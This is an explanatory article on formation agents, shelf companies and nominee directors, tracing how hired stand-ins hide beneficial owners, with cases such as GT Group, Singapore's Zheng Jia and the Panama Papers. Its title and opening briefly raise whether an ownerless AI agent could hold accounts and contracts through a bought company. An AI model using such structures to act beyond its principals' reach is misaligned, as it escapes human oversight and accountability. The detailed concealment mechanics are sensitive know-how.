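# Nominee Directors, Shelf Companies and Formation Agents: Hired Legal Persons and Whether an AI Agent Could Use One

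## What do formation agents sell, and why do people buy it?

A formation agent is a business that registers companies for customers. Many agents, known as corporate service providers, also provide an address, someone to receive official post, and people who will sign as directors or shareholders on the customer's behalf. Some also register companies in advance and leave them unused until someone buys them. The trade is largely legal, and small businesses and multinational groups both use it. Money launderers use it too, because a company can own things and move money while the people behind it stay hidden. The same feature raises the newer question of whether an AI system with no owner could hold a bank account and make contracts through a purchased company.

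### What a company is

A company is a legal person, meaning that the law lets it own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Human beings are legal persons too, but writers on money laundering tend to use the term only for non-human entities. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) uses it for any entity other than a human being that can own property or become a lasting customer of a bank. It is a joint report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units.

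The small business guide in the Australian Parliament's *Company Law Review Act 1998* sets out what follows from this. A company's money belongs to the company, not its shareholders, and the company continues to exist when they sell their shares or die. The company is also responsible for its own debts. Under the later Corporations Act (Australian Parliament, 2001), members of a company limited by shares are liable only for whatever they have not yet paid on their shares. Suppose a company has issued 100 shares at $1 each, the owner has paid the $100, and the company collapses owing $50,000 with $10,000 in the bank. The creditors divide the $10,000. The owner loses the $100 but does not have to sell their house to pay the remaining $40,000.

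In practice the protection can be weaker. A director who lets a company run up debts it cannot pay may be personally liable for them, and a bank lending to a small company may ask a director for a guarantee or a mortgage on a home.

A company has no body, so according to the guide it "must act through other people". Directors manage it, and they or the employees and agents they authorise sign its contracts. Some countries also let one company serve as director of another. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), a study for a World Bank and United Nations programme on stolen assets, cites an industry source who said this is practical because a lone human director may be on holiday, ill or dead when a decision needs a signature. Australian law, however, requires directors to be humans aged at least 18.

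Under the Australian guide, an outsider may assume that a person whom the company has notified to the regulator as its director is its director and has authority to act, unless the outsider knows or suspects otherwise. This rule explains much of the trade. Being listed as a director is valuable in itself because the person listed can sign for the company, and the other side usually doesn't need to check further.

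### The parts for sale

Suppose Ana, an engineer in Lisbon, wants to hold a patent through a company in another country. The company would be a shell company because it would have only the patent and a bank account, with no staff or business of its own. Definitions vary in borderline cases. In *Statement of Associate Director for Regulatory Policy and Programs Jamal El-Hindi* (2006), El-Hindi, speaking for the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, described shells as entities that typically have no physical presence beyond a mailing address and generate little or no independent economic value. He excluded companies that hold significant assets, though he acknowledged that people may call them "shell holding companies".

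Ana can file the registration papers herself or pay a formation agent to do it. Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose leaked files became the Panama Papers, was one such agent. If Ana doesn't want to wait, she can buy a shelf company, which the Australian guide defines as one "that has already been registered but has not traded".

She will probably also need a registered agent, the person or firm that receives official and court papers for the company. If a rival sues over the patent, the papers go to the agent's office, and the agent forwards them to Lisbon. The firm that registers the company often also acts as its registered agent, but the law treats the two jobs separately. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed the 50 states and the District of Columbia for *Company Formations* (2006) and found that 46 of them required a registered agent to have a physical address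 in the state.

Suppose the local law requires a director who lives in the country, so Ana pays a resident to take the post. He is a nominee director, which means that the register shows him as director but he acts on her instructions. If she also wants her name off the list of shareholders, a lawyer can hold the shares for her as nominee shareholder. Ana remains the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever names are on the register. Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), guidance from the financial regulator of a Caribbean island, states that a nominee director is never the beneficial owner. Company law may not recognise nominee directors as a separate category, and Nielson and Sharman stress that a nominee is still a director, whatever he has agreed in private.

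Agents also sell the appearance of an operating business. El-Hindi listed what a "service package" could contain: a state business licence, a street address, an office staffed during business hours, a telephone listing with a receptionist, and 24-hour voicemail. At the same Senate hearing, Levin (2006), in *Failure to Identify Company Owners Impedes Law Enforcement*, described a Nevada firm that had assigned 1,850 "suites" within its offices to companies it had formed, none of which operated there.

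### A shelf company changes hands

Selling a shelf company involves a routine series of forms. Australia is a good place to follow a sale because its public record covers shareholders as well as directors. A builder in Melbourne, for example, might need a company this week to sign a contract.

Long before the builder turns up, a provider applies to the regulator, now the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), to register a company. The application names everyone who has agreed to be a shareholder, director or secretary. At this stage they are the provider's own people, and they are the ones on the public record once the company is registered. The company comes into existence on registration and receives a nine-digit number, which it can use as its name if nobody yet knows what the company will be for.

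The company then sits unused until someone buys it. Sprintlaw's *Buying A Shelf Company In Australia*, a law firm's guide, explains that placeholder directors and shareholders may stay in post until the transfer. A nominee or the vendor itself often holds the few shares. Even critics of nominees accept this use of them, and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) allows that nominee directors can be handy for preparing ready-made companies. The provider pays the annual fees and otherwise leaves the company inactive. IFC Review's *What is a Shelf Company?*, an article in the offshore trade press, stresses this inactivity, which matters because a company that had once signed a contract could bring its buyer somebody else's debts.

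The builder checks the company's ASIC record and, as the law firm LegalVision advises, looks for outstanding liabilities before paying. Where the law requires it, the provider also checks who the buyer is (customer due diligence). Payment doesn't change the register, which still lists the placeholders.

Next the placeholder shareholder signs the shares over to the builder, and the company enters the builder in its register of shareholders. The builder now owns the company and passes a shareholder resolution appointing a new director, who must consent in writing. The placeholder director resigns by giving notice to the company. At this point the builder can also choose a proper name, move the registered office and replace the template constitution.

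The last step is to report the changes to ASIC on form *484 Change to company details*, which covers new addresses, officeholders and share structures. The company has 28 days from a change to report it (in 1998 the limit for a change of director was 14 days), so the register can lawfully be out of date for some weeks. After the form is filed, the register shows the builder's name. A buyer who wanted to stay hidden would have put nominees in both posts. The register would then have shown one set of nominees replacing another, and a reader could not have told that sale from the builder's.

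American records could show much less. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed the states, none asked for shareholders' names in a corporation's founding documents, and only ten asked for directors' names. A formation agent could sign those documents, then resign and pass authority to the new principals. Directors' names tended to appear later, in annual or biennial reports, where 38 states required them. Only three states required those reports to name even one owner. In the other states, a shelf corporation could be sold without the state ever asking who had bought it. No state checked the identity of the people named. These figures predate the Corporate Transparency Act, the federal law that later tried to fill the gap.

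### Why age costs money

Shelf companies began as a way to avoid waiting for slow registries. Cleardocs' *Shelf Company / Shelf Companies Explained*, a page on a legal-documents website, recalls a time when forming a company "took quite a while" and customers could not wait. This reason has since weakened. By 2006, according to Levin, many US states would set up a company in under 24 hours, Colorado processed 99% of its new companies by computer with no human review, and Delaware and Nevada would set one up within an hour for an extra $1,000. But Arizona officials told the Government Accountability Office that approval there typically took 60 days.

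A shelf company offers an old registration date, which a new company cannot. The date doesn't change when the company is sold, so the buyer of a company that a provider registered in 2014 and sold in 2026 can truthfully say it was registered in 2014. Some buyers want an older company so they can bid for tenders, since certain jurisdictions accept bids only from companies that have been in business for a minimum period. Others want to impress customers or investors. Cleardocs lists both motives and concedes that they "may be open to criticism".

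The criticism seems fair. An old registration date reassures people because a company that has lasted has usually spent those years trading and paying its bills. A shelf company hasn't traded, so its registration date is accurate but misleading. Whether it satisfies a tender rule will depend on how the rule defines being in business. Banks can make the same mistake. The FBI told the Government Accountability Office that agents forming companies for criminals abroad often used "aged shelf companies" to give banks and regulators an impression of longevity.

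Sellers' costs also raise the price of older shelf companies. A seller pays statutory fees for every year a company stays on the shelf, and few sellers can afford a large stock of old ones. Companies older than 12 years are very rare, according to IFC Review. Official and scholarly sources rarely publish prices. The best figure available comes from a mystery-shopping exercise by Nielson and Sharman, in which a Swiss provider offered shelf companies dating back as far as 1956, with prices starting above 60,000 Swiss francs. By comparison, the median US state fee for forming a new company was $95 in late 2005.

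The price gap can't be attributed to age alone, because the Swiss companies also came with open bank accounts, a local nominee director and bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds the certificates and leave no central record of ownership. We can't tell from one quotation how much of the price was for the 1956 date and how much was for the account. An open account seems inconsistent with the idea of an unused company, but the definition that FATF and the Egmont Group use allows for an existing customer relationship. FATF prohibited new bearer shares in March 2022, so this bundle should be harder to put together now.

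### Lawful uses and abuses

Nielson and Sharman think many and probably most uses of shells and nominees are innocuous, and Levin, a fierce critic of the trade, agreed that the vast majority of US companies operate legitimately. Nobody has counted how many are misused. Forming a shell company is not a crime, and in 2006 no US agency tracked how often criminals used one. Levin reached his figure of about 12,000 suspect companies by assuming that one-tenth of one percent of 12 million companies were suspect.

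Shell companies are routinely used to hold shares or intangible assets, such as Ana's patent, and to help with mergers and with moving assets across borders. The same qualities make them useful for fraud. El-Hindi reported that his agency had found 1,002 suspicious activity reports, filed between 1996 and early 2005, that appeared to involve shell companies. Of these, 768 described recurring patterns of international wire transfers, involving nearly $18 billion. The reports record what banks suspected and don't prove wrongdoing.

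People sometimes hire nominee directors because the law requires a local director. When Nielson and Sharman set up companies in Australia and New Zealand for their research, they had to supply local resident directors, as any foreign owner would. Investors also use nominees to represent them in businesses they share with others. Each half-owner of a joint venture will want a director who looks after its interests, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development has appointed nominee directors to companies it invests in for much the same purpose. In a corporate group with hundreds of subsidiaries, many of which only hold an asset, one person may reasonably be director of dozens. In estate planning, a nominee may have nothing to do until the owner dies, and then helps to distribute the estate.

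Nominee shareholders also have routine uses. Stockbrokers hold clients' shares in the broker's name so that trades settle faster, and politicians transfer their holdings to nominees while in office to limit conflicts of interest.

Privacy is harder to judge as good or bad, because a nominee who hides an owner's name from a violent former partner also hides it from creditors and detectives. State officials, agents and industry experts told the Government Accountability Office that company owners may want privacy partly to avoid being sued personally. Open records also carry risks. One fraudster used a state's online register to find companies, then posed as the secretary of state's office and charged them for a filing that no law required. Oregon began removing some details from its online records in cases such as domestic abuse.

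The nominee's role in the company does differ. The joint-venture director knows the principal and the business, and has the skill to defend the principal's interests. The nominees that Nielson and Sharman call "signatures for sale" may know nothing about either. ICIJ described their arrangement as relying on three private documents: a promise to follow the owner's instructions, a power of attorney that hands control back to the owner, and a signed but undated letter of resignation.

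US immigration and customs officials investigated a Nevada corporation that had received 3,774 wire transfers, worth $81 million, in almost two years. They had a suspect, but other people had handled the transactions. Nobody was prosecuted because the investigators could not show that the suspect was the beneficial owner.

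## How does a stand-in director let someone else run a company unseen?

The nominee trade depends on company registers listing directors but not what they have privately promised to other people. The three private documents that ICIJ found behind nominees in the British Virgin Islands normally stay off public registers. Ana, the engineer in Lisbon with the patent company, would get all three from the resident she pays to be its director.

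### The three documents

In the nominee declaration, the nominee promises to do only what the owner tells him. ICIJ published an example from 2010 in which Ian Taylor, whose family ran a formation agency in Vanuatu, declared as director of Brad Land Limited that "I shall only act upon instruction from the beneficial owners". The promise is private, so anyone who looked up the company would find the director's name but not the promise. If Ana's director broke it, she might have a claim against him, but a bank or customer who had dealt with him in good faith could usually still hold the company to whatever he had signed.

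With only a declaration, Ana would have to send instructions and wait for a signature. A general power of attorney removes that step. The nominee signs it for the company, authorising Ana to act on the company's behalf, and she can then run it herself. In 2005, a nominee on Nevis signed one that allowed a man in Moscow to open and operate bank accounts for a company called Kordwell Holdings, enter into its contracts and collect its debts and rents. People who do business with Ana will see her name, but only as the company's attorney. Lawyers and employees hold powers of attorney too, so her signature doesn't reveal that she owns the company. Nielson and Sharman add that share registries and company documents rarely if ever mention such a power, and that legal professional privilege may cover it if a lawyer holds it.

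The nominee also signs an undated letter of resignation. Ana can remove him by filling in a date, without a meeting or his cooperation, and the public record will show an ordinary resignation. When Nielson or Sharman (they don't say which) formed an English shell company, the provider supplied a nominee who had signed such a letter, so he could have dismissed her unilaterally and even retroactively. ICIJ describes the letter as protection for the nominee, who can "supposedly" use it to escape liability if trouble comes. ICIJ's doubt seems right, since backdating the letter doesn't change who was really director when the company signed a contract.

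Nominees don't always sign all three documents. Two London flatmates who were directors of more than 200 Russian companies told ICIJ that they had only ever signed the resignation letter. Other nominees sign more. For the English shell, the owner also agreed not to sue the nominee over damage to the company, and the nominee made the same promise in return.

### Shareholders, corporate directors and false owners

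If Ana also uses a nominee shareholder, the nominee votes as she instructs and passes the dividends on to her. Nielson and Sharman consider this role simpler than the director's.

Formation agents often keep a shell company of their own to serve as corporate director of many customers' companies. Nielson and Sharman don't count a corporate director as a nominee, because they reserve that word for one human acting for another, whereas the definitions that FATF adopted in 2022 allow a nominee to be a company. The distinction has some practical importance because a court can, at least in principle, punish a human nominee, but it can do much less to a shell. Companies can also own each other in a circle, with A belonging to B, B to C and C to A, so that following the shares never leads to a human owner. Some countries may prohibit this.

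An owner can also grant a power of attorney without using a nominee director, often for routine reasons. Providers told Nielson and Sharman that in parts of Eastern Europe a foreign owner had to grant one to a local agent to form a company.

The oddest product is the "nominee beneficial owner", which Nielson and Sharman call a contradiction in terms, since a person is either the real owner or a stand-in for one. A provider in Vanuatu quoted US$2,800 for the service, plus 0.5% of the turnover on the company's bank account, saying that its stand-in would have to take on the risk of the transactions. The higher price is understandable, because a nominee who claims to be the beneficial owner makes a false statement, while a registered nominee director really is the director, however little he does. A Cypriot nominee made such a false claim on the British register for a company linked to the 2020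 Beirut port explosion.

### A nominee is still a director

The law treats a nominee as a director, so he has a director's full powers and duties. Nielson and Sharman point out that no private agreement with the owner can transfer those duties to someone else.

The clearest judicial statement of this is *Central Bank of Ecuador and others v Conticorp SA and others* (2015), decided by the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from the Bahamas. The case concerned a Bahamian investment fund that had a single director and presented itself as independent. In three transactions between December 1995 and March 1996, the director signed over cash, loans and shares with a face value of about US$192 million to Conticorp, an Ecuadorian company. In return, the fund received shares, or receipts representing shares, in a banking group that was running out of money. The fund argued that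 its director had only ever followed orders from Conticorp's owners.

Two lower courts rejected the claim, but the Privy Council allowed it and held that the director had breached his duty to the fund. A nominee can't give up his discretion to someone else, "however paltry the amount he may be paid", a phrase quoted in a law firm's note on the case, Mondaq's *Central Bank of Ecuador and others v Conticorp SA and others*. The court also held the people behind him, Conticorp and three members of the family that controlled it, jointly liable for dishonestly procuring and assisting the breach, and ordered them to repay the face value of the loans and shares. The ruling came 19 years after the last transaction, and it helped the claim that everyone knew who was behind the director.

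An owner who gives the orders may also count as a director. Britain's Companies Act calls someone a shadow director if the registered directors are "accustomed to act" on that person's instructions, and people can become one without meaning to. How the rule would apply to instructions from an AI system is a separate question. If Ana's company were British, hiring a nominee would have kept her name off the register, but she and the nominee could both have a director's responsibilities.

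### Why nominees seldom answer for it

A nominee may go for years without anyone asking what he did as director. ICIJ's *Faux Corporate Directors Stand in for Fraudsters, Despots and Spies* drew on client records and emails, largely from two offshore formation firms. Working with *The Guardian* and the BBC, ICIJ reporters identified 28 nominees who had together represented more than 21,000 companies. Some had represented as many as 4,000 each, and fees could be as low as $90. A director who spent one hour a year on each of 4,000 companies would need two years of full-time work to cover them all once.

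Most of these companies were probably doing what Sharman described to ICIJ as "pretty boring things". But one resident of Sark, a Channel Island whose 600 inhabitants once held 15,000 directorships, was a director of a company that shipped weapons to Rwanda that were used in the 1994 genocide. After the British government cracked down on the Sark trade, many of the nominees moved to places such as Cyprus and Mauritius and carried on.

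Distance protects nominee directors. Sharman thought authorities in large economies were very unlikely to seek the extradition of a foreign nominee. ICIJ found that the more brazen nominees chose to live in Vanuatu or Nevis rather than the British Virgin Islands, where British law might have exposed them to creditors' claims.

Finding the nominee may not help an investigator much. The names Stan Gorin and Erik Vanagels appeared on hundreds of companies, including two behind the owner of a ship that pirates captured in 2008 with 33 tanks on board. A Ukrainian journalist traced Gorin to Riga, where he was an insurance broker and denied knowing anything about the companies. A woman who said she knew Vanagels described him as a half-blind vagrant. A nominee who knows nothing is the safest kind for the owner, because the nominee has nothing to tell an investigator.

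### The GT Group

Geoffrey Taylor, a British-born businessman who had emigrated to New Zealand in 1964, ran the GT Group of Vanuatu with his sons Ian and Michael. He also offered himself as a director under the name Lord Stubbington, a type of feudal title that people can buy. According to ICIJ's *Inside the shell*, most of the directorships went to ordinary people. Stella Port-Louis, who had an address in Seychelles, was director of more than 300 New Zealand companies. Nesita Manceau, Taylor's housekeeper in Vanuatu, was director of more than 400. Lu Zhang, whom reporters described as a Burger King employee married to the Taylors' accountant, accepted about NZ$20 for each company.

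One of Zhang's companies was SP Trading, which Michael Taylor registered in July 2009. She was its only director, and its only shareholder was another company, Vicam (Auckland). GT Group owned Vicam from that September, so anyone who traced the shares would have ended up at the agent that formed SP Trading. That December, Thai authorities in Bangkok searched a cargo plane that SP Trading had leased. It was on its way from North Korea to Iran with about 35 tonnes of weapons, worth an estimated US$18 million.

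Within days, the agency GT Group issued a statement, *SP Trading Limited* (2009), denying responsibility for the activities of companies it had formed. Ian Taylor told police he had a law firm's opinion that nominees were not liable if they could show they were only acting on instructions. That opinion is hard to reconcile with New Zealand's Companies Act, which gives nominees the same duties as other directors.

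Other companies from the same source had moved much more money. *From North Korean gun running to El Chapo's drugs cartel*, by the journalist Vaughan, describes one of them, Tormex, whose Latvian bank account handled US$680 million in 2007 and 2008. Tormex signed trading contracts and received payment, then cancelled the contracts and sent the refunds to unrelated offshore companies. A power of attorney would normally lead to the owner, but the one for Tormex formally gave control to another stand-in, a Russian man who had sold his passport details and had never heard of the company when reporters found him.

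The US authorities alleged that Tormex and three sister companies had helped launder about US$40 million through the London branch of the American bank Wachovia, in a case involving Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel. Investigators also linked another Taylor company, Bristoll Export, to the US$230 million Russian tax fraud that the lawyer Sergei Magnitsky exposed before he died in prison. By 2018 New Zealand police had received more than 350 criminal enquiries from abroad about companies the Taylors had set up.

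Zhang was the only person New Zealand prosecuted over the flight, and the charges concerned company forms, not weapons. The High Court of New Zealand's *Lu Zhang v Ministry of Economic Development* (2011) records that she worked as an office manager for one of Geoffrey Taylor's companies. On 74 forms, each for a different company, she had given the office address as a director's home address, as the Taylors had told her to. Each offence carried up to five years in prison or a fine of NZ$200,000. She pleaded guilty, and a judge convicted her but imposed no penalty. She appealed because she feared a conviction would harm her immigration status. The High Court accepted that she had known nothing about the arms, but it upheld the convictions because blind obedience was "not a complete answer to culpability".

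No New Zealand authority charged any of the Taylors, but *Offshore Registration Business Halts Operations*, from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reported that a 16-month official investigation ended with GT Group closing. In April 2026 Australian police arrested Ian Taylor, and the United States is seeking his extradition. interest.co.nz's *Expatriate New Zealander Ian Taylor arrested on the Gold Coast* reported that he faced three charges in a money-laundering case, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. He has always said he was not responsible for his clients' activities or aware of them.

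### How New Zealand changed its law

The European Union dropped New Zealand from its list of countries with equivalent money-laundering controls in 2011, and New Zealand amended its Companies Act in 2014. From May 2015, every new company had to have a director who lived in New Zealand, or who lived in Australia and was also a director of an Australian company. It also had to give the registrar each director's date and place of birth and name any ultimate holding company. Existing companies had 180 days to find a qualifying director, and the registrar removed 2,433 that didn't find one.

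The residence rule might not have stopped GT Group, since Zhang lived in Auckland. Enforcement probably mattered more. A new team in the Companies Office raised inspections of registered addresses from 21 in the 2015/16 financial year to 194 two years later. When Nielson and Sharman formed a New Zealand company in 2018, local providers refused to act as nominees because of the liability they would bear. Nielson and Sharman report that criminal use of the country's shell companies seems to have fallen significantly, although the amendments affected less than 1% of the 550,000 companies on the register.

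### When the arrangement breaks down

Singapore also requires a local director, and a chartered accountant named Zheng Jia built a business on that rule. He registered companies for foreign clients, mostly in China, and charged roughly S$1,000 to S$1,400 a year for a package that included serving as their resident director. Investigators counted 384 companies. When the work became too much, he hired an unemployed man at S$50 a year per company and told him he only had to sign papers. Fraudsters then moved more than US$2 million from scams abroad through the accounts of two of the companies.

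A district judge fined Zheng S$8,500 for failing to exercise reasonable diligence and for helping his recruit to do the same. In *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* (2025), the High Court of Singapore replaced the fine with ten months in prison. Zheng's contracts had limited his duties to signing statutory forms and board resolutions, and the court held this against him because it showed that he had intended to neglect the companies from the start. Prison is now the presumptive sentence in Singapore for professional nominees whose business is to provide little or no oversight, and they must show why they should be spared. This should make the work much less attractive to a resident who earns S$50 a company, though a nominee in Vanuatu has less to fear.

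A bank can disrupt the arrangement by asking the director who owns the company. The FATF standard, as revised in 2022, says that identifying the beneficial owner behind a nominee means finding the human being for whom the nominee is ultimately acting. If Ana's director answers honestly, the bank learns her name, though the public does not. If he doesn't know who the owner is, the bank has a good reason to refuse the account. One Hong Kong provider told Nielson and Sharman that customers could not use its nominees to open accounts. The revised standard also asks countries to choose between making nominees disclose their status and their principal, licensing professional nominees, and banning nominees. Under the disclosure option, the public would at least see that a director was a nominee.

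The nominee may also stop obeying. Signing a power of attorney doesn't normally take away his authority as director, so he and Ana can both bind the company. After the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos died, the nominees and proxies who had helped him hide money in Switzerland apparently took control of much of it against his family's wishes. One lawyer defended nominee directorships to Nielson and Sharman by describing an owner who had a mental breakdown and began giving ruinous orders. The lawyer, as director, ignored the orders until the owner recovered. Nielson and Sharman pointed out that the nominee might be the one to have the breakdown. The owner would then face a long and expensive lawsuit, and couldn't have the decisions struck down on the ground that the director was only a nominee. They conclude that an owner has to trade control for secrecy. The undated resignation letter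 helps, but Ana has to find out what her director is doing before she can use it.

An owner who works through an intermediary has to trust that person too. Harneys' *Directors betrayal and authority*, a law firm's note on a later Privy Council case, describes an owner whose agent obtained a wider power of attorney than before and used it to sell the company's only asset. The owner replaced the board, and the company sued its former director for missing the warning signs. The company lost in all three courts, largely because of how the owner had set things up. The owner could not simply have sued in his own name for breach of a director's duties. Solicitors Journal's *The Duomatic principle and ostensible authority* explains that directors owe those duties to the company and not directly to the person behind it.

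## What did the Panama Papers show about the trade?

Formation agents depend on intermediaries too. The Panama Papers, leaked internal files from Mossack Fonseca, let outsiders see how the firm dealt mostly with banks, lawyers and accountants, and rarely with the people who would own the companies it formed. A second leak showed that in 2016 the firm could not identify the owners of most of its active companies in the British Virgin Islands and Panama.

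### A wholesaler of companies

In 1986, Ramón Fonseca merged his one-secretary law office in Panama with a firm headed by Jürgen Mossack, a German-born lawyer. Fonseca later said they had "created a monster", according to ICIJ's *Panamanian Law Firm Is Gatekeeper To Vast Flow of Murky Offshore Secrets*. Panama was then an awkward base because evidence was growing that its military ruler, Manuel Noriega, was involved in money laundering and drug running. In 1987 the firm opened a branch in the British Virgin Islands, which had recently made it easy to set up offshore companies without publicly naming their owners or directors. About half of the companies in the firm's files, more than 113,000, were incorporated there.

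The firm moved business between jurisdictions when conditions changed. In 1994 it helped Niue, a Pacific island with fewer than 2,000 people, write a law on offshore companies, then signed a 20-year deal for the exclusive right to register them. By 2001 it was paying the equivalent of $1.6 million towards a government budget of about $2 million. That year two large American banks stopped dollar transfers to Niue over fears of money laundering. When Niue began to end the arrangement in 2003, the firm encouraged customers to re-register their companies in Samoa. After the British Virgin Islands cracked down on bearer shares in 2005, the firm moved its bearer-share business to Panama.

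Customers expected this service. In 2012 the British Virgin Islands tightened its rules again, and an intermediary in Cyprus asked where he could move his customers' companies if things got much worse. According to ICIJ's *Panama's Revolving Door Shows Global Challenge of Offshore Reform*, a Mossack Fonseca official first mentioned Anguilla, but recommended Panama after deciding that Britain would probably put the same pressure on Anguilla.

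Mossack Fonseca billed more than $42 million in 2013, and by the time of the leak in 2016 it had over 500 employees and collaborators in more than 40 offices. ICIJ called it one of the world's five biggest wholesalers of offshore secrecy. It was a wholesaler because it supplied companies to banks and lawyers, who ordered them for wealthy clients. HSBC, UBS and Credit Suisse were among the banks it worked with.

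The firm supplied nominee directors and sold both shelf companies and made-to-order ones. Newsroom Panama's *The Closure of the Lava Jato and Panama Papers Cases* (2026) reported that a Panamanian appeal court later accepted that the firm had a team that did nothing but trade in companies. Several witnesses in the same case described a practice of signing blank documents. This would suit a seller of shelf companies, because staff could fill in the details once there was a buyer. The firm also registered yachts and aircraft, and its asset-management arm handled at least $1.2 billion of customers' money between 2007 and 2015.

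Someone copied the firm's files and passed them to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which shared them with ICIJ. Almost 400 journalists worked on them before the first stories appeared on 3 April 2016. OCCRP's *Panamanian Law Firm Is Gatekeeper* (2016), its edition of the ICIJ article, puts the leak at more than 11.5 million documents, dated from 1977 to December 2015. They mentioned 214,488 companies, trusts and foundations, and 14,153 clients. If "client" here means an intermediary, which is how the firm used the word, each accounted for an average of about 15 entities.

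### From a customer to a bank account

One of the best-documented disputes over the firm's companies began in Las Vegas before the leak. NML Capital, controlled by the hedge fund investor Paul Singer, was pursuing money linked to Lázaro Báez, an Argentine businessman close to two former presidents. NML claimed in court papers that Mossack Fonseca had created 123 Nevada companies, which Báez had used to steal millions of dollars from government contracts. The firm was subpoenaed for details of any money that had passed through the companies.

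Mossack Fonseca replied that its Nevada office, legally a separate company, was not part of the firm. Mossack testified under oath that the firm neither owned the office nor controlled its daily operations. In effect, he was relying on the same separation between legal persons that his firm sold to customers. In March 2015 the judge ruled that the firm and the office were the same entity, because Mossack and Fonseca had signed the Nevada manager's contract, she took all her directions from an employee in Panama, and the firm's website advertised the office's services as its own.

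The firm's leaked records later showed that it wholly owned the Nevada company. In emails, staff discussed cleaning the logs on the office's computers, and one reported that a colleague had "brought all documents to Panama". The firm denied hiding or destroying documents that might be used in an investigation or lawsuit. The parties settled. ICIJ's account doesn't trace any of the 123 companies to a bank account.

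Another investigation into Báez did reach one, although a different Panamanian law firm had formed the entity involved. Argentine officials described most of the chain in a request for help to Panama, and the law firm itself told ICIJ about the bank's role:

1. The customers were Báez's four adult children, whom the officials named as the real beneficiaries.
2. The intermediary was a Swiss bank, which sent instructions to the law firm in Panama.
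3. In 2011 the law firm created the Kinsky Foundation. A private foundation can hold assets as a company does, and Panamanian law did not require anyone to reveal its founders or beneficiaries.
4. The foundation moved $25 million through a Swiss account.
5. The money went on to two Argentine companies that Báez controlled.

The law firm told ICIJ that it had followed Panamanian law and acted on instructions from a "highly regulated Swiss banking entity". Nobody had accused it of wrongdoing. Argentine prosecutors had charged Báez with embezzlement and money laundering, which he denied. If their account is right, a bank in one country and a law firm in another had each done a routine job, and the foundation's papers in Panama didn't have to name anyone in the family.

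Mossack Fonseca sometimes went further and hid its customer's identity from the bank. It helped a financial advice author from New York hide $1 million from the US tax authorities by having one of its workers pose as the owner of an investment account at HSBC in Guernsey. Nielson and Sharman found the same service, a "nominee beneficial owner", on sale in Vanuatu. Mossack Fonseca told ICIJ that it did not provide such services to deceive banks.

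### The search for the owners

On 9 March 2016 the firm's staff discovered that someone had copied its data. They then tried to find out who owned the companies they had been running. ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients* described the search using a second set of files, dated from early 2016 to the end of 2017.

Two months after the discovery, the firm still could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands and 75% of its 10,500 in Panama. Together that is at least 27,800 of 39,000 companies. The firm had recently told ICIJ that its "thorough due diligence" on clients often exceeded what the rules required.

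The firm's staff wrote to the intermediaries, many of whom could not help or resented being asked. Nicole Didi, a Swiss wealth adviser who acted for 80 of the companies, replied about one owner, "THE CLIENT DISAPPEARED!" A Florida lawyer complained that the firm kept asking for more documents, sometimes a day after its last request. According to internal emails, the firm suggested that an accountant in Uruguay write out and backdate a document about a company controlled by the family of Argentina's president. He refused, reportedly because a handwriting expert would easily detect it.

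Some owners were easy to find once somebody asked. Aides to Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, sent an electricity bill to prove his identity, and the actor Jackie Chan provided a passport scan and an American Express statement. The percentages measure gaps in the firm's files in May 2016, so they include companies whose owners were willing to identify themselves as well as any whose owners were hiding.

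### How a firm can run a company without knowing whose it is

A shell company needs very little from its owner. An intermediary can pay the annual fees and pass on any instructions, and the nominee directors can sign any documents. Because the British Virgin Islands did not require owners' names in public filings, a company there could exist for years without anyone at Mossack Fonseca having to record its owner's name.

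The firm also had a legal argument for not asking. Its lawyer, Guillermina McDonald, said it defined its clients as the lawyers, bankers and accountants who placed the orders, and that it "always" knew what it was required to know about the owners. By that definition, the firm only had to know who Didi was to have identified its client. But customer due diligence also covers the beneficial owner. The firm avoided checking owners itself by relying on outside lawyers to vouch for them. A senior director, Josette Roquebert, admitted in an email that relying on certain third parties was "a gray area" and "could be considered a breach" of the law in Seychelles. Auditors there later found that the local office had violated six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations.

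Relying on somebody else's checks can fail even when the file contains a name. In the 1990s, another Panamanian law firm set up at least five companies that the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet ultimately used. One of the firm's partners told ICIJ that Barclays Bank in Miami had ordered them for a Chilean lawyer who was acting for Pinochet but had told neither the bank nor the law firm. He said the firm learned of the connection in 2004 and then moved to resign as the companies' registered agent.

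Mossack Fonseca sometimes had no record of who owned a company it served. In 2005 Costa Rican Olympic officials asked the firm to help them get clear title to a property held by one of its companies. Mexico had confiscated the property from Rafael Caro Quintero, a drug trafficker in prison for murdering a US agent, and it had eventually passed to the officials. The shareholder entry in the company's file read only "No data found!" A lawyer at the firm worked out that Caro Quintero appeared to be the real owner. Mossack, who was one of the company's three directors, wrote, "I don't want to be among those Quintero visits after jail," and the firm decided to resign.

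Regulators gave the firm little financial reason to change. The British Virgin Islands fined it several times in 2012 and 2013, including $37,500 for failing to properly screen a son of Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's former president. That fine was less than 0.1% of what the firm billed in 2013. Finding tens of thousands of owners would have cost far more and annoyed the intermediaries who brought in the business.

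### The firm closes and the courts acquit

The political effects came quickly. Iceland's prime minister resigned in 2016 over an offshore company that he and his wife had used to hold nearly $4 million in bonds. By the end of that year, the firm, its intermediaries and its clients had faced 150 official or corporate inquiries in 79 countries. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, left office in 2017 after the supreme court disqualified him.

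Mossack Fonseca cut its fees and operated under different names in some places, but banks were refusing to process payments to it and customers were leaving. It closed in 2018. Many of the companies only needed a new agent. When Didi's complaints became too much for the Seychelles office, its manager told her to go elsewhere and pointed her to a list of 67 other firms in Seychelles offering the same services.

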